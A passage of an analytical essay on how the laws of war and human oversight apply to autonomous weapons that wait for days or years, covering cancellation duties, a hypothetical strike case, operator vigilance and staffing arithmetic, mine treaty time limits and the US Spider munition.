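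The standard of foreseeability makes the long patrol even harder to justify. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one relevant change every 60 days, the chance of at least one within a year is 99.8 per cent. It would therefore be foreseeable in January that something important would change by December, even if the particular change came as a surprise.

States could test how far they disagree by applying each view to the same case. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides scenarios for such a comparison. UNIDIR had announced the work as a *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026), with cases in the air, on land and at sea, each followed by questions about legal compliance. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops between 31 August and 3 September where government delegates could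 discuss the scenarios. Running one scenario twice, first with a half-hour mission and then with a year-long one, would show whether delegates who accept a single judgement for the short mission would also accept it for the long one.

### Must an attacker keep the means to cancel?

A duty to cancel an attack has little effect if the weapon has no radio. On a narrow reading, Article 57(2)(b) binds only people who can still stop the attack. Armies have long fired shells and missiles that nobody can recall, and few lawyers think that the Protocol made them unlawful. When Algeria joined the Protocol in 1989, it declared that the "feasible" precautions in Article 57(2) depend on the information and means available at the time, according to the text held by WIPO, a UN agency. Some lawyers would conclude that a commander who has no means of recalling a weapon breaks no rule by failing to cancel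 the attack.

Under that reading, an armed force would have a reason to leave the radio out of its weapon, because it would have to respond to bad news only if it could still stop the attack. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, argues that the people responsible must keep the practical ability to meet their obligations, which requires enough information about the attack and enough power to change the weapon's behaviour as circumstances change. Article 36 likewise reads the duty to cancel as implying a capacity to do so, but it says only that some way to intervene "may be necessary" for a system that operates over a longer period. It does not demand human approval of every strike.

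The ICRC's argument is more convincing and rests mainly on the choice of weapon. Attackers must take all feasible precautions when they choose their means of attack. If they could use a weapon that lets a person intervene after launch, and this would reduce the danger to civilians, the law may require them to choose it. They can't excuse a failure to intervene by pointing out that the autonomous weapon they chose did not allow it.

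A shell that cannot be recalled can be lawful because a radio link to it would save almost nobody. A weapon that patrols for a year and cannot be recalled might not be lawful, because a receiver that can accept a stop order could prevent months of unlawful strikes. The case for installing a receiver on the patrolling weapon is very strong if it is practical.

"Feasible" still allows for military and technical reasons to operate without a link to the weapon. Where those reasons apply, the law does not require a link, but the commander has to justify more at launch. A commander who launches a weapon in January and will be unable to stop it in June must be able to justify, in January, that it will still be active in June. The ICRC says that weapons without a way for people to intervene must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves.

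It also says that neither such a mechanism nor instructions issued before an attack are enough on their own to satisfy the duty to take precautions. This partly answers the blog post's argument for relying on the machine. Software that breaks off an attack is a useful precaution, but it cannot detect a ceasefire. Article 36 quotes the Swiss lawyer Marco Sassòli's remark that "only human beings are addressees" of this law. Even when a machine carries out an instruction to break off, the duty belongs to the people who decided that the instruction was good enough.

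In its paper, the ICRC combines its reading of existing law with proposals for a new treaty. It finds a basis for human intervention and deactivation in the existing duty to cancel an attack, but it also wants states to write these requirements into the treaty, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what current law demands. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the law already makes it hard to justify a long-lived weapon that nobody can stop, but not that every state accepts a legal duty to install a communications link.

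### Surrender, wounds and ceasefire

Some facts that make a strike unlawful arise only after the weapon is launched. A soldier who is fighting at launch may be wounded a minute later. Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unable to defend himself because he is unconscious, wounded or sick, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Even careful operators can't know at launch which soldiers will later be in that position.

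Surrender is hard to describe in software because people surrender in different ways. The ICRC notes that states disagree even about the white flag. Belgium and France are among those that treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A sensor may also fail to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle from one about to raise it.

Article 41 protects a person who is recognised as out of the fight, or who "in the circumstances, should be recognised" as out of it. If a soldier raises his hands two seconds before a shell lands, the gunner had no chance to recognise the surrender and has done nothing wrong. When a weapon searches for soldiers for an hour with no operator, nobody can recognise a surrender either, but the attackers created that situation by choosing the weapon. If they expected people to surrender or to lie wounded in the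 area, it is hard for them to use their own absence as an excuse.

The ICRC goes further and argues that using swarms of such weapons against people could amount to denying quarter, meaning fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which Article 40 prohibits. A first drone might wound a soldier, and a second might then select him because he still matches the target description. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Limiting flight time would be a poor substitute, because a soldier can be wounded in the first minute.

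People can know about a ceasefire without seeing the target, and it usually affects every weapon on the front at once. A strike after a ceasefire may break the agreement even if the target is still military. A tank does not become a civilian object just because its crew has stopped shooting for a week, and destroying it might still give an advantage if the fighting resumes. Under Article 52(2), however, an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", and that advantage may be gone if the war is really over. A strike on another country's forces in peacetime may also violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

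Surrender and a ceasefire call for different safeguards, because an operator with a live camera but no news from headquarters could see a surrender and respond to it but would not know about a ceasefire.

### Who should make the later decision?

The launching commander is the obvious candidate to make a decision after launch, because that person knows what the weapon is for and which assumptions mattered, and is plainly one of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The commander will usually still be on duty during a half-hour mission, and may be the only person who could act in time, but may have left long before a decision is needed on a one-year patrol.

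The successor on watch has current information and usually has access to the controls, so is usually the best person to respond to changes in the area or a faulty weapon, provided that the original commander passed on the reasons for the launch. The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57(2)(b) is not limited to the person who launched it, so it can also bind a successor who learns that the strike would be unlawful.

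A recent article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a similar problem over a much shorter period. An officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike on a target that AI has recommended. Analysts from an allied country, whom the officer has never met, spent 16 hours studying the target. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not set a standard for this decision. The article suggests that units record which AI model made the recommendation, its confidence level and how people checked it. A successor who inherits a waiting weapon would need at least as much information, including the weapon's target description, the reasons for placing it there and what would invalidate them.

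Higher command is better placed than a local officer to decide that hostilities have ended, because it may learn of a ceasefire hours earlier and can stop many weapons at once. But it is poorly placed to judge whether the object in front of a particular sensor is an ambulance. A government that reserves every decision for its headquarters might therefore respond well when hostilities end but poorly when a soldier is wounded.

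The designers could also be counted as the human decision-makers, because their rules determine what the weapon treats as a target and when it breaks off an attack. But they usually write those rules before launch, often years before, when they cannot know which road the weapon will watch or who will be living beside it. A software update to a deployed weapon is an exception. Changing how the weapon recognises tanks, for example, is a decision made after launch, and it could affect every weapon of that type on the same day. The ICRC says states must carry out a new legal review when a change alters a weapon's function or effects.

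So none of these people can make every later decision. The officer on watch should be able to stop the weapon in response to local facts, and higher command should be able to stop it because of a ceasefire. The law doesn't prescribe this division, but an armed force probably could not take constant care for a year without a similar one.

### A strike after the launching officer has left

Suppose an army captain places an automatic launcher with six missiles above a mountain road in January and activates it for a year. It attacks only the enemy's tracked troop carriers. No civilians are using the road, but the captain knows the road is the only way out of two villages. The launcher can receive a stop order by radio. In April she moves to a training school, and another captain takes over her company.

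In September the villages flood. The enemy permanently transfers ten of its carriers to a civilian rescue service, which marks them with a blue triangle on an orange background, the international sign of civil defence. The enemy government reports this through a neutral country, and the message reaches the army's headquarters on 3 September. On 9 September the launcher, whose heat sensor cannot detect the sign, destroys one of the carriers and kills two rescuers and eight villagers.

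The Protocol protects civil defence equipment as civilian property, so the carrier was no longer a lawful target. The weapon had worked as designed, and its target description covered only vehicles that were military by nature, as the ICRC recommends. That description had been accurate in January but no longer was in September.

The first captain's responsibility depends on what she could reasonably foresee in January. She could not have predicted this flood, but she knew civilians might need to leave by that road during the year. If she activated the launcher for a year with no plan for checking the road, she may have failed to take feasible precautions then, and her move in April would not undo that failure. If she ordered a weekly check and passed the order on, her position is much stronger.

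The second captain did not plan the original attack, but he is now conducting the operation, so he owes constant care, and he can stop the launcher. If he received the message and did nothing, he is the person most clearly at fault. He could not excuse himself simply by saying that someone else made the launch decision, because he decided to leave the weapon active. If nobody told him that the launcher existed, the people who organised the handover bear more responsibility.

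The rules on command responsibility do not fit the captain well. Under Articles 86 and 87, superiors must prevent and report violations by their subordinates, and can be responsible if they knew enough to expect a violation and did not take feasible measures to stop it. A launcher is not a subordinate and cannot commit a violation, so the captain answers for his own failure to act. The rules would apply to his colonel, if the colonel knew that the captain was leaving the launcher on despite the message.

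Headquarters had the message for six days. Perhaps the officers there knew that the carriers were now civilian but not that a launcher was watching that road, while the company knew about the launcher but not the transfer. In that case, it had not "become apparent" to any single person that the attack would be unlawful. If that were a complete defence, an armed force could avoid the duty to cancel through poor organisation. A better reading would make the duty depend on whether the information could reasonably have reached the person who could stop the weapon, and six days was probably long enough for that.

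The designers would share the blame if they had told the army that the sensor could recognise protective signs, or if the stop order would not have worked. Otherwise the blame would be the army's alone, because it knew what the launcher could detect and chose to use it there anyway.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The Protocol treats attacks on civilians as war crimes only if someone commits them wilfully, which lawyers usually take to include recklessness but not carelessness. The second captain might meet that test if he understood the message and knowingly left the launcher active. A clerk who forgot to forward it would not, though the army could still discipline the clerk. Article 91 makes the state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and the state may owe compensation for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

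Where the mistake lies also depends on which of the three views of an attack one takes. If the whole year was one attack, the main question is whether the judgement in January was good enough, and the next is whether anyone had to cancel the attack. On the ICRC's reading, the first captain had to foresee this kind of strike, and the attack was still under way when the message arrived. On Article 36's reading, the September strike was probably a new attack, so a person should have judged it on the facts in September, whether or not a message had come.

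Suppose the launcher had no receiver. The second captain could not have stopped it by radio, but he could have tried to destroy or disable it, and the army could have warned the rescuers about the road through the neutral country. If neither was possible, the most serious questions would be about the decisions made in January. If the army had left out the receiver because the enemy could use it to take control of the launcher, it would have at least an arguable defence. If it had done so to save a little money, choosing that launcher for a year-long wait would itself probably have breached the duty to take precautions.

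## How much can people oversee over days or years?

An officer who is supposed to approve or stop a strike needs a message from the weapon, enough attention to judge it, and a colleague to take over at the end of the shift. An armed force can easily arrange this for a half-hour flight, but keeping it up for a year takes a large organisation. Even the US Air Force, which has long kept armed drones over war zones around the clock, has often been short of people to do it.

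### What a link can carry

Distance adds little delay to a radio message. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 35,800 kilometres up, so a message relayed through it travels at least 71,600 kilometres. At the speed of light this takes 0.24 seconds, so a question and its answer take about half a second. Somebody deciding whether a parked truck is a target would not notice this delay, although somebody landing an aircraft by remote control would.

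Capacity is a tighter limit. If live video from one weapon takes 2 million bits per second, 500 weapons sending it day and night would need a billion bits per second. If each weapon instead sent two 100-kilobyte pictures a day, together they would need about 9,000 bits per second on average, roughly a hundred-thousandth as much.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses. A weapon waiting near the enemy may be much closer to the enemy's jammers than to its own operator, whose signal reaches it weakly. Video often fails before short messages do, because a sender can repeat a short message until it gets through. An operator may therefore lose the video and still be able to order the weapon to stop, though the order may not get through in time. Unreliable links are a problem for medical robots too. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited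 bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the obstacles to moving a surgical robot from a civilian hospital to a military one.

Under water, the main alternative to radio is sound, which travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres per second, 200,000 times slower than radio, and carries far less information. The capacities in the table below are round numbers chosen for illustration, but the travel times are calculated from the speeds of light and sound.

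| Link | Assumed capacity (bits per second) | Travel time for a question and answer | Time to send a 100-kilobyte picture | Time to send a 100-byte report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio over 30 km | 1,000,000 | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.8 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Geostationary satellite | 1,000,000 | 0.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Sound under water over 10 km | 1,000 | 13 seconds | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds |

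On these assumptions, a submerged weapon could send "probable submarine, bearing 040" in about a second. Sending a detailed sonar image would take 13 minutes, during which a submarine moving at 10 knots would travel more than two nautical miles. The time *T* needed for a human answer would then probably exceed the decision window *W*, even if the officer answered at once. The weapon would also need a nearby buoy or vessel to relay the message by radio.

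A submerged vehicle can instead surface at set times to use a satellite. If it does so once a day, a stop order issued at a random moment takes 12 hours on average to reach it. Navies also send orders to submarines by very low-frequency radio, which penetrates some way below the surface but can carry only text, and only slowly. The transmitting antennas are enormous, so a small vehicle could receive orders this way but not reply, and its owners might never learn whether a stop order had arrived.

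### Watching for something that rarely happens

Even with a perfect communications link, people are bad at watching for rare events. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, traces the research to British aircrews in the Second World War, who flew over the Bay of Biscay watching radar screens for German submarines. It describes the crews as well trained and obviously motivated, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched.

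The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "Clock Test", published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer moving round a dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

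*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one laboratory, the share of signals people detected fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. A commander therefore cannot solve the problem by ordering a crew to stay alert. Operators who alternated half an hour on and half an hour off would probably watch better, but the crew would need twice as many of them.

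Psychologists still disagree about why performance falls. Signal detection theory separates two explanations, a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression made by a real signal and the average impression made by everything else, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports a signal. In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals while *d′* stayed the same, but J. Mackworth and Taylor found that *d′* fell. Some early researchers thought the pace of events explained the difference, with a stricter criterion causing most of the decline when events are slow. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations in the data.

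A crew minding waiting weapons sees few signals, so its members are likely to let their attention drift or grow reluctant to report doubtful signals. These lapses are safer for civilians when the weapon needs a person's approval to strike (a human in the loop), because the force loses a target if an operator misses a request. When the weapon can strike unless a person stops it (a human on the loop), an operator who misses a mistake lets the wrong strike go ahead.

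Some researchers attribute the decline in vigilance to laboratory conditions. According to *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019), Hancock thinks the cause is dull displays that take away people's sense of control, which real work may not do. Warm and his colleagues reply that automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is. The British aircrews' performance declined even though they were at war, which gives Warm's view some support. Wohleber and colleagues also describe military drone missions as often monotonous and cite a 2005 drone study in which vigilance declined.

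### One operator and several vehicles

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, tested work closer to overseeing weapons. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They became less able to keep their attention on the task during the session, but they generally reacted faster to events, so a test of reaction speed alone would have missed the problem. Cummings and colleagues think the findings should affect both how engineers design such systems and whom employers choose to supervise them.

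Operators watching weapons that wait are even less busy than operators with 30 minutes between inputs. If an operator has ten weapons and each detects two objects a day, there is a detection every 72 minutes on average.

Alerts can help some operators more than others. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant work two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but were possibly unsuitable for those who could concentrate for long periods. An armed force might therefore have to adapt its alerts to each operator.

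The research doesn't establish a safe number of weapons per person. In a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 48 men watched 4, 8 or 16 targets on a simulated air traffic display for two hours. Only those with 16 targets took longer to notice signals over time. Jerison found in 1963 that people watching three displays got worse from the first signal. But in experiments by Adams and his associates, people watching 6 to 36 sources showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the effect of complexity "perplexing". A navy that assigned ten weapons to each operator would have to test that ratio with its own crews and screens, over shifts as long as the real ones.

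### When the software is usually right

Automation bias is a further problem when software selects the targets and a person only confirms them. It is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other information contradicts it.

The best military evidence in the public record comes from air defence, where people have supervised automatic targeting for decades. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) describes operators who have too little to do, because the system handles most tasks, and then too much, when they suddenly have to decide, often within a couple of seconds. The system is also so complicated that they may misunderstand what it is doing. Her evidence includes three airliners that air defences shot down, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two cases of friendly fire during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. She concludes that people still authorise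 attacks, but that the quality of their control is compromised.

These disasters show that having a person in the system does not reliably prevent a wrong shot. They do not show how often operators correct the machine, because shots that operators rightly refuse seldom become public. They also do not separate the effects of automation bias from those of haste, poor training or bad displays. An experiment testing whether military operators catch known errors would give better evidence about any particular weapon.

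The vigilance research suggests why such errors would be hard to catch. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target from 2 to 36 per cent. People detected a smaller share of the targets when targets were rarer. An operator checking a weapon's requests is looking for the software's mistakes, which become rarer as the software improves.

Suppose 500 weapons together send 1,000 requests a day. With poor software, 100 of the requests are wrong and the operators catch 80 of them. With better software, only 10 are wrong, but the operators have come to expect correct requests and catch only 5. The better software is still worth having, because wrong strikes fall from 20 a day to 5. But wrong requests fell by a factor of ten and wrong strikes only by a factor of four, because the operators now catch a smaller share of the errors. An operator who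 approved every request would now be right 99% of the time, and so might appear to be doing the job very well.

An armed force could counter this by mixing false requests into the real ones and telling operators afterwards how they did. This would give them the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers. People who first train with frequent signals also do better later, when signals are rare. But the tests would take up operators' time, and the software would have to make sure that approving a false request could never fire a weapon.

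### The crew behind one drone

The US Air Force has published figures on how many people round-the-clock supervision takes. Its unit is the combat air patrol, or combat line, which GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) defines as a near-continuous 24-hour presence over one region, including the flights there and back. Several aircraft take turns providing it. A crew consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras.

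According to GAO's *Air Force* (2014), an audit of the drone workforce, the official ratio was ten pilots for each patrol by a Predator, an armed drone since retired. Air Force officials considered ten too few because the study behind the figure left out work such as launching and landing the aircraft and evaluating flight safety. The Air Force calculated that it needed 1,600 to 1,650 pilots for 65 patrols, or about 25 for each, counting those in command and staff posts.

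Pilots are a small part of the staff behind a drone patrol. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the total for one patrol by Predators or Reapers (larger armed drones) at about 170 people, while another report in the magazine gives roughly 180. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, writes that they come from more than 30 career fields, and a U.S. Air Force caption with the same title puts the total at nearly 200. The totals probably differ because the Air Force counted at different times and included different people.

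The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists staff by role but gives no source for its figures. It counts 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators and 10 mission coordinators at the main control centre, another 4 pilots and 4 sensor operators for take-off and landing, and 30 people who work on the video. Patrols by the Global Hawk, a high-flying reconnaissance drone, used a larger share of their staff for image analysis, some 160 of about 260 people. Automating the flying therefore removes only a small part of the work if people still have to interpret the images.

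A waiting weapon would need fewer people than a Reaper, since nobody has to fly it and it doesn't send back a constant stream of intelligence. But the Air Force's experience also shows that staffing standards can slip when demand rises. The actual ratio ranged from 7 to 8.5 pilots per patrol, and officials told GAO that it had at times dropped to 6. The Air Force had tried to refuse some requests for more patrols because it had too few pilots, but the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, overruled some of the refusals. The Air Force's own instructions warned that too low a ratio harms combat capability and flight safety, but it had set no minimum.

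The Air Force was still short of drone crews in September 2019, when it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 authorised posts and 919 sensor operators for 1,277, according to GAO. In a survey of more than 800 crew members between 2009 and 2011, nearly half of those flying combat missions reported high levels of stress and exhaustion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress* reports that researchers linked these symptoms more often to long, erratic schedules than to exposure to combat. A government that promises one operator for every ten weapons in peacetime may struggle to maintain that ratio in the second year of a war.

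### A worked example with 500 weapons

Staffing one seat around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours of work. If each person works 1,700 hours a year after leave, illness and training, the seat needs about five people. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real force.

Suppose a navy has 500 waiting weapons and wants people to watch all of them constantly, with each operator watching ten. It would need 50 seats and about 258 people, or 100 seats and about 515 people if the operators work in half-hour turns to stay alert.

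Now suppose that each weapon calls an operator only when it detects something, which happens twice a day, and that the operator takes ten minutes to judge each contact. The 500 weapons produce 1,000 calls and 10,000 minutes of work a day. That would keep just under seven operators busy around the clock, so the navy needs seven seats and about 36 people to staff them.

Five people per seat is optimistic by the Air Force's standards. Its official ratio of ten pilots per patrol means each pilot spends about 876 hours a year at the controls, half as many as in the example. With ten people per seat, the navy would need 500 people for constant watching and 70 for answering calls.

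The figure of 36 people also assumes that calls arrive evenly. Seven operators on duty at a time would be busy 99 per cent of the time, so they could hardly catch up after a busy hour. If calls arrive at random and the time needed for each varies widely around ten minutes, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly three hours before anyone looks at a call, and most targets would be gone by then. Having ten operators on duty at a time, which takes about 52 people, would cut the average wait to about 40 seconds, so a modest reserve solves the problem.

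Many weapons could still call their operators at once. Weapons along the same coast will detect the same fleet, and a faulty software update could make hundreds of them report fishing boats as targets on the same morning. The enemy could also send decoys to keep the operators busy.

Suppose 100 weapons call within a few moments, each with a 20-minute decision window. Even if all seven operators are free, they can judge only 14 calls properly, at ten minutes each, before the windows close. To answer all 100, they could spend only 84 seconds on each, or 21 seconds if the windows were five minutes. To give every call ten minutes within the 20-minute window, the navy would need 50 operators on duty, which requires 258 people in total, the same number as constant watching.

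Under that pressure, approval can become a formality without anybody intending it. Operators who refuse every recommendation from the software that they cannot examine may let an attack through and have to explain why. If they approve, they will usually be right, because the software usually is. They have no time to look for the chart or second sensor reading that might prove it wrong. Their commander may still receive a record showing that a person approved all 100 strikes.

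A rule that unanswered calls expire would protect people near the targets, but some targets would escape. It would also give the enemy a reason to flood the operators with decoys. The navy would then be tempted to let the weapons strike by themselves whenever the queue grew too long, when a software mistake could do the most damage.

### What each form of oversight demands

The table below ranks forms of oversight from most to least demanding. The last two rows add assumptions to the example. In a daily review, two officers spend an hour on each of 25 groups of 20 weapons, checking whether the reasons for leaving them active still hold. For recall, someone who can send a stop order is always on duty.

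| Form of oversight | What the link has to carry | People for 500 weapons | What people can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | Continuous video or sensor data | 258, or 515 in half-hour turns | Changes near the weapon and wrong targets, if the watcher notices them |
| Approval on contact | A picture and an answer within the decision window | 36 on average, 52 for short waits, 258 for the surge | Wrong targets, if the operator has time |
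| Periodic review | An occasional status report, and new orders if needed | 11 | A ceasefire, returning civilians or a mission that has lost its purpose |
| Power to recall | A short stop order, in one direction | 5 | Only what other people have discovered and reported |

Constant watching takes a lot of staff time and depends on the kind of attention that people lose fastest, so it suits a few weapons over short periods best. Approval on contact uses people better because they have a specific question to answer. But it needs few people only if the calls are spread out, and it needs a link that works when the target appears, whereas a review can wait a few hours for jamming to stop. The 11 people in the example also depend on intelligence staff, not counted in that figure, to find out whether civilians have returned.

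Specialists disagree about how far down this table an armed force may go. Bode and Watts want governments to keep and strengthen direct human assessment of specific targeting decisions in real time, which for most waiting weapons would mean approval on contact. Hepworth and colleagues, like American officials, object that "meaningful human control" implies constant supervision. They argue that as each person becomes responsible for more robots, that person should move from control to command, which means setting the purpose and limits and leaving the details to subordinates.

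Command in this sense resembles periodic review and would need far fewer people. But it works among soldiers because a lieutenant who understands the purpose of an order can see when it no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines can meet several of the principles of such command only in some contexts. A mine cannot judge whether its orders still make sense, so its commanders have to check this themselves, and more often than they would with a lieutenant.

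Recall would also take more people than the last row suggests. Five people with a stop button are of little use if nobody tells them that the war has ended, so recall needs at least some review as well. Together the two would take about 16 people for the 500 weapons. They could respond to a ceasefire within hours if the link worked, but the software would still identify every target.

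## How can a weapon be designed to come back to a human for a decision?

A weapon can be designed to keep working until someone orders it to stop, or to stop unless someone orders it to continue. The two designs behave much the same while the communications link works, but if the link fails, the first will keep striking because an order to stop can't reach it, while the second will stop. As early as 1907, governments agreed that some sea mines should stop working soon after the people who laid them lost control of them.

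### Time limits in the mine treaties

That rule is in Hague Convention VIII, a treaty on naval mines that explode on contact. In the US State Department's published text, Article 1 forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. None of these rules depends on a message reaching the weapon.

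Anchored mines that stay in place have no fixed deadline. Governments promised only to do "their utmost" to make them harmless within "a limited time", and to remove them after the war. A government that stopped watching a minefield had to warn shipowners, but it could delay the warning for military reasons.

The convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship without being touched. The article concludes that the convention has nevertheless influenced customary law. Article 1 was written to prevent dangers such as drifting mines, which shipping authorities still warned of near the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

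On land, the main time limits are in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), which lawyers usually call Amended Protocol II. It is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the UN treaty register. The protocol's deadlines cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

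If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but no more than ten may still work after four months. If 1,000 do fail, a back-up has to disable at least 990 of them. The protocol calls this back-up self-deactivation, which means that an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. A battery is a sensible back-up because it runs down whether or not anything else in the mine works.

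Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same limits, unless soldiers mark and fence the area, watch it, and clear the mines before they leave. For mines that throw fragments in a narrow arc, soldiers can do without the fence for up to 72 hours if they stay right beside the mines and keep civilians out. A hand-laid munition that a soldier fires by remote control is not a mine under the protocol's definitions, so the 30-day limit does not apply. The drafters in effect accepted a timer, a guarded fence or a human trigger as alternative protections against explosives left in place.

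The protocol is weaker for other mines. It does not cover anti-ship mines, and it requires self-destruction or similar mechanisms in scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible". The back-up mechanism in these anti-vehicle mines should disable them when they no longer serve the military purpose they were placed for. A timer cannot detect when that happens, so somebody has to guess the time in advance.

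### How well have self-destructing mines worked?

American self-destructing mines have timers of between four hours and 15 days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business* (2005). The same paper reports that US forces scattered 117,634 mines over Kuwait and Iraq in 1991, mostly from aircraft. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the American watchdog group POGO, summarises congressional auditors' later findings. The reported failure rate of 0.01 per cent should have left about 12 duds, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait found 1,977.

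Even if the other six sectors contained none, that is a failure rate of 1.7 per cent, about 170 times the expected rate. It would still be within the 10 per cent that Amended Protocol II later allowed for failures to self-destruct. The count alone can't show whether it would also be within the limit of one in 1,000, because that limit covers only activated mines that still function. Some of the 1,977 may never have armed and others may have had dead batteries, but a clearance team has to treat them all as dangerous.

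The Department of Defense disputed the figures in its reply to the auditors' draft. It objected that they had confused landmines with other unexploded ordnance, which made the mines look less reliable than they were. The department puts the chance that an American mine is still active after its set period at 6 in 1 million, on a page about a later landmine policy. At that rate, fewer than one of the mines scattered in 1991 would be expected to have stayed active.

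The two sides are partly counting different things, since the Pentagon's figure covers mines that stay active and the contractor counted objects on the ground. The US stocks are also aging. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that they date from 1997 or earlier and calls their failure rates unpredictable and often unknown. Newer evidence might come from Iran, if *Understanding Landmines*, by the Quaker lobby group FCNL, is right that US forces used self-destructing anti-tank mines near Shiraz in March 2026.

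GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) found that the effect of using self-destructing mines in the Gulf War was unknown, so it isn't clear what they achieved in return for this risk. The record suggests that timers remove the great majority of mines, though nobody has measured the rate well in the field, and that people still have to clear the ground afterwards.

### Spider, a mine with an operator

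The US Army developed the Spider to replace anti-personnel mines that stay active indefinitely. A Spider field has up to 63 control units, each with six small grenade launchers and a set of tripwires. When somebody touches a wire, an operator at a remote station gets a signal and decides whether to fire.

The first design also had an autonomous mode. DOT&E's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, a report for 2006, describes a control station that let the operator either fire the munitions or direct them to act autonomously against intruders. In this mode, anyone who touched a wire would set off the grenades.

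Human Rights Watch argued that this override made the Spider the kind of anti-personnel mine that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids. The United States had not joined the treaty, but many of its allies had. The treaty allows the Claymore, a common directional mine, when a soldier sets it off by command, but forbids it when a victim sets it off with a tripwire.

In 2001 the Pentagon told Congress that it wanted the override because the service chiefs believed a system without it would be inadequate for battlefield conditions and "electronic countermeasures", which include jamming. The Pentagon later added that the operator could take back control at any time. But an operator who switches to the autonomous mode because of jamming may be unable to switch back until the jamming stops.

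A State Department official defended the Spider in 2005 as a short-duration mine that would not add to the world's landmine problem. That is a fair answer to the concern about old minefields, but it doesn't help a civilian who touches a wire on the first day. Human Rights Watch (2006) reported on a Senate bill that would have stopped the government from buying any weapon designed to be set off by a victim.

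By 2009 the Army had removed the autonomous mode. DOT&E gave no reason, but concluded that the loss, together with the system's complexity, made it harder for a unit to control and fight with the field. The Army had already started a two-year programme to make up for the loss when it sent 66 partial systems to Afghanistan in 2009. In 2016 an Army product manager said in Shephard Media's *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)* that national landmine policy required a person to press the button. That describes the policy in 2016, but the 2009 policy still allowed self-destructing mines that victims set off. Political pressure may have contributed to the mode's removal, but these accounts don't confirm it.

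In a May 2010 test of the operator-only version, soldiers laid and maintained the munitions and achieved lethal effects against simulated attackers in 15 of 16 missions, DOT&E reported. Success depended on training, clear rules of engagement, and good communications between the operator and the observers. The operator needs observers watching the field because a tripwire cannot show who touched it. DOT&E's account of the test does not mention jamming, so the result does not settle the service chiefs' main objection.

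The same test showed the drawbacks of making a weapon fail safe. A Spider unit permanently disables itself if anyone tampers with it, but 22 of 43 new units disabled themselves without any tampering, because of complicated software and safety features. Only nine of 30 units survived as many reuses as the Army required. A platoon running 20 units for 60 hours could use up to 86 disposable batteries, worth $2,400. At that rate, a year-long watch would take about 12,500 batteries and cost $350,000. Two years later, DOT&E still rated the Spider effective and lethal but with "poorly demonstrated suitability".

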